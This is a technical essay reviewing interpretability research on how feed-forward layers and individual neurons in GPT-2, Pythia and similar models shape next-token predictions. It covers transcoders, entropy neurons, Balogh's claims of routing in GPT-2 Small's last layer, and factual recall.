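Transcoders, which Hanna and Ameisen used to study articles, are meant to make that property visible. A transcoder has the form of an ungated feed-forward layer with many more hidden units, called features. Training reduces the error in its imitation of the original layer's output and penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any token. Each feature has one direction that it reads and one that it writes. If an earlier feature writes $d$ and a later one reads $e$, the direct effect of the first on the second is the first feature's activation times $e \cdot d$. As with a neuron's effect on a token, only the activation depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) used this split in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to trace circuits through feed-forward layers, including those for the greater-than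 task.

A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer but writes to the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their method for tracing individual predictions on this design. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The transcoders had 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all, with about 79 active at a time. Their token accuracy was 59%, so they imitated the model only roughly. For the analysis, the researchers added the remaining error back in to restore the original layer outputs on each prompt.

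They chose the features with the strongest effects on the ten most probable tokens after "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then varied the start year to see how each feature responded. Some of the strongest features promote late years but respond surprisingly little to the start year. The top feature for the answer 18 promotes end years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It supports 62 even after a start year of 90. By the earlier definitions, this behavior is close to a constant preference.

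Other features responded to a very narrow range of start years. One had an effect only for start years from 6 to 14, promoting end years between about 10 and 30. Another had an effect only when the start year was 11. A fairly influential feature worked against the task, promoting low years after low start years. A more surprising one promoted even end years after odd start years. In ordinary text, this feature is most active where the second half of a contrast is due, as after "pros and".

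The replication recovered features that favour large numbers, with much less manual work than the original study, but it did not recover a clean cutoff that moves with the start year. Using a single prompt may partly explain this, since selecting features with a prompt about a war that began in 1711 will favour features specific to 11, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts. The evidence about triggers was also inconsistent, since the feature that had an effect only for start year 11 is active in ordinary text before various numbers below 30. Goodfire's researchers could only speculate about why.

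Goodfire's measure also doesn't isolate the contribution of any single feed-forward layer, because it adds up everything that a feature writes to its own and all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a toy model, whose true computation is known, in which the transcoders replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. If something similar happened in GPT-2, the route from layer 8 through layers 9 and 10 could show up as a single step from layer 8 to the output.

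Transcoders for single layers avoid this problem but have others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 of them and found that many features are copies of individual neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing directions. In late layers, these copies typically account for about half or more of all feature activity. They also compared how the transcoder's output and the real layer's output respond to small changes in the input, which roughly tests whether the two have the same triggers. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while the other features alone scored only 0.05.

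The other features can still be useful. When the task was to detect a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases that way, so a feature with a clear trigger may describe the training text better than it describes the layer.

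### What the weights reveal

One could instead try to read the trigger directly from a neuron's input weights. This works best in the first layer, where the only inputs are token and position vectors and whatever the first attention layer has copied. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention over a long stretch of text. For these heads, the normalising total in the attention formula stays fairly stable from text to text. Gibson measured it once, on a single calibration text, and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined effect on a neuron $j$ is then approximately a weighted sum over the preceding tokens:

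$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \cdot \text{contribution}(j, x_i).$$

The first factor depends only on the position of token $x_i$, and one can compute the second for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on more text. Sorting the vocabulary by the second factor shows which tokens turn the neuron on. For neuron 704, the highest-ranked tokens include "UK", "favour", "Labour" and "centre", and the lowest-ranked include "program", "mom", "favor" and "color". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, although it was never active on the calibration text. Across 1,000 other texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution to such neurons. It was less accurate for text with an unusual share of common function words, such as the Bible.

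This is good evidence about what triggers the neuron, but a switching claim also needs evidence that the neuron changes the model's prediction. Neuron 704 could plausibly affect whether the model predicts " colour" or " color", but eleven more layers follow, and Gibson did not trace the neuron's effect on the output. The method also depends on the way GPT-2 encodes position, which most newer models do not use.

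Even in a one-layer model, the largest weights can be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation, so each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from three paths: the direct path from the current token and its position, attention, and the feed-forward layer. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but none of the three paths ranks "E" first. The direct path ranks " Mrs" highest, attention ranks "ely" highest and the feed-forward layer ranks "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly well on all three.

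The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight. The model has to fit the connections among 4,096 tokens through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so it cannot set each connection independently, and some end up large without being useful.

They measured two properties to separate such weights from useful ones. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when the weight is removed. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", because other paths nearly always outweigh it, and it is harmful whenever it has an effect. Across the whole model, with a transcoder in place of the feed-forward layer,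 removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Almost all of the most effective connections were helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

One of their transcoder features shows how this affects the search for triggers. The feature is active on line breaks in repetitive blocks of code. Its largest positive input weights come from token positions, but position has little net effect because it also reaches the feature through attention, which almost cancels the direct effect. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The most effective weights are negative and come from other kinds of white space. They keep the feature inactive unless the current token is a line break, while input from attention indicates that the text is the right kind of code. A list of the feature's strongest positive inputs would have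 missed both parts of the trigger.

In deeper models, identifying the context from a neuron's weights also depends on which vectors are used to represent the tokens. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and tried to predict each neuron's eight strongest input tokens from its weights. Comparing the input weights with the ordinary vocabulary vectors recovered only 7% of them, against 1.6% by chance. Oskin then replaced each vocabulary vector with the average input the layer receives when that token is present, and agreement rose to 58.9% after correction for chance. Agreement fell as the list of tokens grew longer, and for the top 256 of 512 candidates it was worse than guessing. Weights can therefore help choose the first few tokens to try in a minimal pair, but they don't show where the neuron stops responding, which a claim about a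 threshold requires.

### Activity and importance

A component can respond strongly to a context in which it makes no difference. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this distinction into a method for taking apart the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where piece $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. A second network learns to estimate which pieces matter at each token. Training demands that the model's output survive the removal of the others in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, this left about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position.

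One component in an attention layer reads strongly from nearly all linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems". It usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because its effect depends on a second component that responds to those words. Someone looking only at the first component's activity would conclude that the verb alone is the trigger, when the output depends on the combination of the verb and the earlier word.

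The method may also help with the narrow features that Goodfire found in the greater-than task. When Braun and colleagues gave transcoders more features, broad features split into more specific ones, but when they allowed more weight pieces, the number in use stayed about the same. A feature that is active only for the year 11 could result from such splitting, but nobody has yet applied the method to that task.

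So far the decomposition is only approximately faithful. Keeping only the pieces it marks as important raised the loss from 2.71 to about 3, roughly the original model's loss after a tenth of its training. The guarantee against adversarial removal is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of pieces to remove, the output was still recognisable, but after 160 steps it was unrelated to the original.

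### How many components carry a prediction?

Oskin mainly asked how many of the model's 46,080 components one prediction needs, where a component is a feed-forward neuron or one channel of an attention head. The answer depends heavily on how one treats cancellation. Suppose three components add 4, 3 and 2 to a token's logit, while 10,000 others add 0.01 each and another 10,000 subtract 0.01 each. The net contribution is 9, and the three large components alone reach 90% of it. The positive contributions sum to 109, and reaching 90% of that takes 8,913 components.

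In the trained model, a median of 53 components reached 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token. Ignoring the negative contributions raised the count to 11,974, and adding up absolute values raised it to 23,971. The contributions against the predicted token were 20 times as large as the net, and the median ratio across 18 models was 7. Most of the components' contributions for and against a token therefore cancel out, so a single neuron's contribution means little without the total from the rest of its layer.

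Contributions alone don't show what a prediction depends on, so Oskin also removed components, starting with the largest contributor. The predicted token changed after a median of 13 removals. In a separate search, a median of 8 components were enough to produce the token when Oskin set all others at that position to zero. Eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors produced it in only 7% of them. The search uses the predicted token as its target, and different starting points can lead to different sets, so this is another case in which explanations are not unique. The sets typically span about five layers.

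These results are evidence against accounts that name one neuron, because removing the strongest contributor to a typical confident prediction leaves the top token unchanged. They are weaker evidence about whole layers, because a layer contains thousands of these components and several of the important ones may share a layer. Oskin also measured contributions to a single token's logit rather than to the difference between two tokens' logits, so the 53 could include a neuron that promotes drinks in general.

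To study competing tokens, Oskin collected pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, so only earlier context can explain the difference. Across six models, the components that contributed most to a token when it won still contributed about half to three quarters as much when it lost. The net contribution to the losing token remained positive in at least 95% of pairs. It lost because the components supporting the winning token contributed more, by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight of these components changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs. Removing eight components that lowered the losing token's logit made that token win in only 8 to 26% of pairs, and would have raised any other token about as much. Oskin found no components dedicated to suppressing a particular competing token. A search for the context that changes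 the prediction should therefore focus on what makes the winning token's supporting components more active.

That search can end many layers before the layer that promotes the winning token. In one of Oskin's examples, the text ends with "When everything is going well then you just" and the model predicts " have". The one component whose removal changes this prediction is an attention channel ten layers before the last layer. It acts through a neuron in layer 10 on a last-layer neuron that promotes " have" more than any other token. That last-layer neuron would be the natural candidate for a single-neuron account, but removing it does not change the prediction.

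## Does the last layer of GPT-2 Small choose the token?

A model's last layer is a good place to test for a switch because no later layer can change what it adds. In two papers from March and April 2026, Balogh describes the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from 0) as a router with two states, and identifies neurons that indicate which state applies to the current token. The states differ in how much nonlinear processing a token gets. Balogh did not measure whether the layer also switches between predictions, meaning that its preference between two given tokens reverses from one state to the other.

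### Seven neurons and an eighth

For the March paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh ran the model on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the best linear map from the layer's inputs to its outputs. The distance between the map's output and the layer's actual output measures how much nonlinear processing the layer does at a position. Balogh compared the 25% of positions where this distance was smallest with the 5% where it was largest, counting a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.1.

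Seven of the 3,072 neurons are on at 75 to 99% of the nearly linear positions but at only 16 to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 is on at 0.4% of the nearly linear positions and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls the seven "consensus" neurons and neuron 2123 an "exception handler". When more of the consensus neurons are on, neuron 2123 is on less often and the layer adds a shorter vector to the residual stream. The last three columns of the table come from an experiment in which Balogh removed the layer's output.

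| How many of the seven are on | Share of positions | 2123 on | Length of output | Perplexity with the layer | Perplexity without it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% |

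Balogh also describes the relation between 2123 and each of the seven as "a hard IF/ELSE", but the figures for single pairs show a weaker relation. For example, exactly one of neurons 2 and 2123 is on at 95.7% of the positions where at least one is on. But neuron 2 is on at 78.3% of all positions and 2123 at 11.3%, and two independent neurons with those rates would reach 89%. According to the published counts, 2123 is on at about 5% of the positions where neuron 2 is on and about 35% of those where it is off, so 2123 is usually off even when neuron 2 is off. The relation becomes sharp only when we count all seven together.

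Two controls suggest that the pattern is real. In each of 1,000 trials, Balogh drew seven random neurons that are on more than half the time and one that is on at 1 to 10% of positions. The eighth neuron's rate differed by at most 53.5 percentage points between positions where none of the seven were on and positions where all of them were, compared with 94.3 for the real group. The output lengths differed by more than the real group's factor of 2.77 in only 10 trials. The real group's pairwise exclusivity was less unusual, and 220 trials exceeded it. In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, neuron 2123 was on at about 78% of positions however many of the seven were on, and the output length did not vary at all. The pattern therefore comes from training and not from the shape of the activation function.

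The comparison with random neurons slightly favors the real eight, because Balogh picked them out of 3,072 for their contrast and the random groups were not selected that way. In the April paper, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a new search on 512,000 tokens of the same corpus found the same seven neurons. This makes a lucky selection unlikely, although the selection criteria in that paper differ from those described in March.

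### Removing the layer

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ positions

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln p_i\Big).$$

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens. Where none of the seven neurons is on, removing the layer raises perplexity from 5.4 to 7.7, so the mean probability falls from 18.5% to 13%. Where all seven are on, the mean probability falls from about 2.5% to 2.3%.

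Balogh used zero ablation, so some of the rise at each level could come from removing a constant contribution. The difference between 43% and 10% would probably persist at least partly under mean ablation, but nobody has reported that experiment.

Setting only neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level. Forcing it on where all seven others were on had no measurable effect either. The neuron indicates which state the layer is in but doesn't control it, and Balogh compares it to a display that counts votes. The name "exception handler" misleadingly suggests control, as does the paper's earlier description of the neuron as one that "triggers" the full computation. The word "routing" also needs some care because, as Balogh acknowledges, all 3,072 neurons compute their activations at every position, so tokens have no second path to take.

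### How much processing, not which token

Neither the distance from a linear map nor the length of the output measures the output's direction. A layer could add one vector of length 194 and another of length 70 that both favour " coffee". The amount of nonlinear processing doesn't show whether the layer chooses the token either, since a purely linear layer can favour different tokens in different contexts.

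The output vectors suggest that neuron 2123 and the seven do not act as a switch. In the April paper, Balogh compared the output vector of 2123 with the mean output vector of the seven and found a cosine similarity of 0.838, where 1 means the same direction. Balogh interprets both sides as pushing towards the same vocabulary and differing only in when they are active. By contrast, the two neurons in this model that respond to "this" and "these" push towards opposite forms of the noun, as the two halves of a switch should.

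The evidence that the two states are cleanly binary is also weaker than it appears. In March, Balogh used eight neurons (mostly different from the eight above) to predict whether a position was among the most nonlinear quarter. Knowing only whether each neuron was on or off gave 79.2% accuracy, and knowing the exact activations gave 78.8%. Balogh concludes that reducing the activations to on and off loses essentially nothing. But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so even the exact activations provided little predictive information that could be lost. They were more useful for predicting the length of the output, explaining 36% of its variance compared with 22% for the on/off states.

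The layer does still change the winning token at some positions. For the April paper, Balogh looked at 77,950 positions where all seven neurons were on, which is where the layer supposedly does the least. The layer moved the correct token into first place at 7,674 of them and displaced it from first place at 3,530. It therefore changed whether the top prediction was correct at about 14% of these positions, and raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The share of positions with a new winner must be higher, because this count leaves out cases where one wrong token replaced another.

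That is good evidence that the layer determines which token is predicted, but a layer with a constant preference could produce the same result. A layer that always raised " the" would make the prediction right at some positions where " the" comes next and wrong at others where it doesn't, without ever favoring a different token. Testing whether layer 11 does more than this requires measuring its contributions to the logit difference between specific tokens, such as " the" and " a". The runs that produced the 14% would also supply these measurements.

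### Lower average probability, better perplexity

Where all seven neurons are on, the layer reduces the average probability of the correct token. The probability falls to 0.85 times its value without the layer in the March paper, and by 0.020 in the April paper. Balogh concludes that the layer does harm at these positions and suggests that skipping it would improve the predictions, but removing it there made them worse, raising perplexity by 10.1%.

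Both can be true, because an average of probabilities and an average of their logarithms reward different things. Here are two invented positions, with the probability of the correct token at each:

| | First position | Second position | Average probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.405 | 11.2 |
| With the layer | 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.382 | 10.1 |

The layer lowers the average by a little more than 0.02, and removing it raises perplexity by 10%. In the average, a loss of 5 percentage points at the first position far outweighs a gain of 0.3 points at the second. The change in perplexity depends only on ratios, so a 30% increase at the second position outweighs a 6% decrease at the first.

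GPT-2 was trained to minimise the average of $-\ln p$, and by that measure the layer helps at these positions. One can call it harmful only by preferring the other average. Balogh leaves it to future work to measure how much skipping the layer raises perplexity, but the March figures suggest a substantial increase.

The two averages would diverge like this if the layer made the model's predictions less confident, lowering the probability of correct tokens that had been likely and raising the probability of correct tokens that had been unlikely.

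### The neuron groups of the April paper

In April, Balogh added names for 20 neurons, including 2123, and grouped them by how often they are on when 2123's activation is above 1. The table gives each group's share of the output length at those positions, and the change in perplexity over all positions when the group is set to zero.

| Group | Neurons | Role according to Balogh | Share of output length | Change in perplexity |
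|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates, repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | | 81% | +2.1% |

The five Core neurons, including 2123, produce more than half of the output by length but have almost no effect on perplexity. That small average combines a rise of 2.4% where few of the seven consensus neurons are on with a fall of 0.4% where many are. All 20 together account for a rise of 2.1%, whereas removing the whole layer in March raised perplexity by 16.9%. These effects need not add up, but most of the layer's contribution to prediction evidently depends on the roughly 3,040 unnamed neurons. Balogh likewise calls the routing legible and the rest entangled. A full account of the named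 neurons would therefore still leave out most of what could determine which of two tokens the model predicts.

Balogh treats the Core neurons as one fused unit because they are on at almost exactly the same positions. For the pair that overlaps most, both are on at 99.8% of the positions where either is. But this comparison covers only positions where neuron 2123 is strongly active, and the Core neurons are on at 90 to 100% of those. Two unrelated neurons, each on at 99.9% of these positions, would overlap just as much.

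Balogh also tested 160 prompts with a factual answer, adding up what the unnamed neurons contribute to each token's score. The correct answer ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts. "Paris", as the capital of France, ranked 6,092nd. Balogh infers that the layer amplifies or suppresses answers that attention has already brought to the last position. That may well be right, but a low rank does not rule out a decisive role. If "Paris" and "Lyon" were the leading candidates, only the difference between their scores would matter, and the layer could add more to "Paris" than to "Lyon" while still ranking "Paris" 6,092nd.

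For each of 20 facts, Balogh also set to zero the 20 neurons in this layer that a standard attribution method ranked highest. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons therefore tend to lower the answer's probability, and many of the same neurons rank highest for different facts. The published results give the change in probability but not how often the top answer changed.

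### Where the two papers disagree

The papers study the same layer of the same model on text from the same corpus, so their basic counts ought to match. They do not:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| 2123 on, with a threshold of 0.1 | 11.3% | 70.9% |
| 2123 on, with a threshold of 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Positions where none of the seven is on | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Positions where all seven are on | 25.9% | 38.1% |

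In April, unlike in March, Balogh applied the threshold to the activation's absolute value, which could explain part of this. GELU can output values as low as about −0.17, so a weakly negative activation then counts as on. This may be why the seven consensus neurons seem to be on more often. It can't explain the figures for neuron 2123, because no negative activation reaches an absolute value of 1.0 and the two rates at that threshold still differ by a factor of almost two. In April, Balogh also describes the neuron's usual activation as around 0.3, which the March rule would have counted as on.

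The opposition between neuron 2123 and the seven consensus neurons, which matters for the central claim, is strong in the March paper and nearly absent in the April paper at nominally the same lower threshold of 0.1. In the March counts, neuron 2 is on at only 32% of the positions where 2123 is on, compared with 78% of positions overall. In the April analysis, five of the seven are on about as often when 2123 is on as they are in general (0.96 to 1.01 times their overall rates).

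The positions where none of the seven neurons is active also seem to differ between the two papers. Balogh's March paper describes them as function words whose next token is easy to predict, and the typical probability of the correct token there is 13% without the layer. In the April paper, 27% of them are paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and the probability of the model's top token averages only 5.7% across all of them before the layer acts. The same set of positions could not produce both probabilities, because the correct token is never more probable than the top one. Combining figures from the two papers is therefore risky, even when both refer to the same number of active neurons.

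The March paper reports a similar structure in layers 7 to 11, with one consensus neuron in layer 7 and seven in layer 11. The April paper reports nothing comparable before layer 11, but I would not put much weight on that result. The automatic search that found nothing in the other layers also found nothing when Balogh applied it to layer 11, where the structure is known to exist, so it cannot show that the other layers lack it. The greatest overlap it detected between two neurons in layer 11 was 0.123, while the group already known from March had 0.998.

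A smaller discrepancy concerns an experiment on 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" instead of "struggled". Balogh found no difference in the activation of neuron 2123 between the two versions, which is a useful negative result about what triggers it. The paper also reports that the critical word is more surprising in the second version in 10 of the 15 pairs, by a median of 3.1 bits, but its table of results shows 8 pairs and a median of 0.3 bits.

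### Larger models

Balogh reports that the clean pattern doesn't appear in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, but the check could hardly have found it. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and Balogh examined layer 11, in the middle. For GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the text also gives layer 11, but the table caption gives layer 35, the last. In both models, Balogh looked at neuron 2123 and seven others with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, because shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the layer computes. Neuron 2123 in one model therefore has no relation to neuron 2123 in another.

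The April paper predicts an equivalent structure in the last layer of deeper models, but testing this would require a new search in each model. Balogh also suggests that the sharp division into two states may be a by-product of small size, because a layer with only 3,072 neurons has less room for gradual alternatives.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, an earlier study by Balogh, gives some idea of how the last layers of larger models differ. Balogh replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with its best linear approximation. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the last layer raised perplexity by 12.3%, the largest increase of the layers tested, and replacing layer 8 raised it by 1.6%, the smallest. In GPT-2 Large, the largest increase was 3.7%, at layer 31. The last layer of GPT-2 Large seems to depend on its nonlinear part much less than the last layer of GPT-2 Small does.

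The same study gives a reason to be cautious about naming triggers. Balogh trained a simple classifier to decide whether the linear approximation was good enough at each position. At first, the classifier appeared to separate function words from content words. Balogh then listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear part of layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and tested the list on other Wikipedia articles. Of the tokens that occurred often enough, 31.5% still needed the nonlinear part, while the linear version now did better for 26.8%. Tokens' need for the nonlinear part in one set of articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with their need in the other. The labels in the routing papers, such as "clausal continuation" for neuron 2, also come from a single corpus, and Balogh cautions in March that nobody has validated them independently.

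The study also describes some middle layers of GPT-2 Medium as actively harmful, because the model improved after Balogh made four of them linear and trained it further. Perplexity fell by 13.5% in the longest such run, but by 14.8% when the original model got the same amount of further training, so most of the improvement must come from the training. Only a version that could mix the linear and nonlinear outputs improved more, with a fall of 17.3%.

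### Rare tokens

Rare tokens are a natural place to test whether last layers process difficult tokens through a special mechanism. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average in the last feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, then measured the change in loss. A neuron's influence declines steadily with its rank for common tokens, but for rare tokens the top 15 to 20 neurons have more influence than this decline would predict.

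These extra neurons don't form a group that acts together. In GPT-2 XL, the clustering score was 0.11 for those with excitatory effects and 0.07 for those with inhibitory effects, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. Particular attention heads don't seem to control them either. Removing the most influential head lowered their activations by 8.2%, removing a random head lowered them by 7.4%, and removing all the heads in a layer lowered them by 45.3%.

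Liu calls these findings correlational. They do not directly contradict Balogh's, because Liu uses "routing" to mean attention that selects certain neurons, while Balogh uses it to mean a division of tokens into two states. Still, the results make it less likely that last layers in general rely on a separate module for hard cases. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so the measure also does not show which token gained probability when a neuron was active.

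### Neurons that adjust confidence

A different account of last layers explains several of Balogh's results better than routing does. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons with unusually long output vectors that hardly affect any logit directly. It calls them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the prediction, which is how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary.

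The long vectors have so little direct effect because the unembedding maps a few directions in the residual stream to almost nothing. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. This still makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number. Suppose " coffee" leads " tea" by 3 logits and gets 95% of their combined probability. If an entropy neuron makes the normalising constant 1.5 times as large, the lead shrinks to 2 logits and the share to 88%, but " coffee" remains more likely than " tea".

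Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once normally and once with the normalising constant held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, holding the constant fixed removed up to about 80% of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B, though in Pythia and Gemma models holding the constant fixed removed only 30 to 40% of the effect.

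The earlier work lists six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small: 584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910. Five of these are among Balogh's 20 named neurons. Three of those five belong to the Core, including 2123, and two are Differentiators. Neither routing paper cites the earlier work.

The overlap explains the Core's odd combination of a very long output and a very small effect. It also casts doubt on the role Balogh gives the Core. If nearly all of a neuron's output lies in dimensions the unembedding ignores, a list of the tokens it promotes reflects only the small remainder, and a "push towards function words" may be mostly an effect of reading that remainder. The similar directions of 2123 and the consensus neurons could partly reflect the same ignored dimensions. With the normalising constant held fixed, a neuron of this kind contributes almost nothing to any logit difference,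 so 2123 is a poor candidate for a neuron that favours one token over another.

The two accounts also differ on what activates neuron 2123. Balogh writes that it responds when the model is still uncertain about what is happening. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, the model's predictions became much more certain and 2123 became more active. When they disabled the attention head most responsible for copying repeated text, the neuron's activation fell again. So 2123 is active in at least some contexts where the model predicts the next token with high confidence.

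Its effect there was small, in line with Balogh's result. Neuron 2378 had the largest effect. Preventing its activation from rising during the repeat lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, and by up to 20% for repeated phrases in ordinary text. The neuron makes the model's predictions slightly worse when the model is right and much less wrong when it is confidently wrong. The two invented positions above show the same tradeoff. Entropy neurons may partly explain why layer 11 lowers average probability while improving perplexity, but nobody has measured how much of the difference they explain.

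Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence for the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They retrained GPT-2 models so that the normalisation divides by a fixed number instead of one that depends on the residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons that had regulated confidence then had no effect on the loss, and the model became overconfident. Ordinary retraining also weakened these neurons, so the retraining itself may account for part of their lost effect.

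Baroni and colleagues also measured how much this normalisation distorts direct contributions. In the original GPT-2 Small, the gap between an attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit and the effect of removing the head's output was about half the size of that effect. In the retrained model, the two were identical. The error should be smaller for differences between two tokens' logits than for the single logits measured here, but it is large for such a widely used measure.

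Entropy neurons do not explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model and the assistant trained from it have largely the same entropy neurons but differ in confidence.

Entropy neurons also change the top prediction in a few cases, because their outputs do not lie entirely in the ignored directions. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". It replaced the activations of the last layer's entropy neurons with their averages and counted how many answers switched to the one in the prompt. In Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's training switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Among answers that had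 come from training, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second kind of confidence neuron that can reorder tokens more directly. Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the frequencies of two tokens, such a neuron contributes

$$s\,(\ln f_A - \ln f_B)$$

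to their logit difference, where $s$ depends on its activation. With $s = -0.1$ and one token 100 times as common as the other, the neuron takes 0.46 logits from the common token's lead. That is enough to change the winner if the lead was small. One neuron in Pythia 410M does suppress common tokens in this way. Like other ungated neurons, however, it pushes in only one direction.

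## When several facts fit, does a layer select one or promote them all?

About two hundred country names would fit the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", but only one is right. A feed-forward layer could help by selecting Italy. It could also raise the logits of countries in general, with the rest of the model selecting among them. In that case the layer would not be a switch between " Italy" and " Spain", even if it greatly improved the answer.

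### All the countries at once

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this in Pythia-2.8b with 106 prompts about ten relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the sport an athlete plays. They computed each component's direct contribution at the last position to the correct answer, to other answers of the same kind (Spain, Egypt), and to other facts about the same subject (Rome).

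The feed-forward outputs, summed over all layers, promoted many answers of the right kind but promoted the correct one less than the others. For the Eiffel Tower, the fifty most promoted tokens included Niger, Haiti and Nepal but not France. For the capital of England, Budapest and Oslo came first, and London was not in the top fifty. Changing the subject made little difference. When the prompt named a different athlete, the layers promoted mostly the same sports by similar amounts.

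Information about the subject came mostly from attention. Some heads read facts off the subject and write them to the last position whatever the question is, so they promote "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Others respond to the relation and raise many answers of the right kind, and a third group does some of both. Leaving aside a few components that pushed against the correct answer, these three groups supplied 18%, 24% and 27% of its logit, and the feed-forward layers supplied 30%. The feed-forward layers also raise many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one, but removing their direct contributions still increased the loss by between 105% and 714%, depending on the relation.

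An invented example shows how this can work. It leaves out the mixed heads.

| Added to the logit of | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5.5 | 6 |

The subject heads score Rome highest, the relation heads score Italy and Spain equally, and the feed-forward layers give Spain a slight lead. Italy has the highest total, although no row ranks it first on its own, because it is the only token that every row promotes. Pythia's actual ranking for the Colosseum prompt shows traces of such a sum, with Italy first, Albania second and Rome third.

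Without the feed-forward layers, the totals would be 5, 2 and 6, and Rome would win. So these layers change the winner in the example, even though they favor Spain over Italy. If the prompt asked for the city instead, and the layers added 3 to every city and nothing to countries, their contribution to Italy minus Rome would go from +3 to −3. Together, the layers switch between Italy and Rome depending on the relation, but they have almost no effect on the choice between Italy and Spain.

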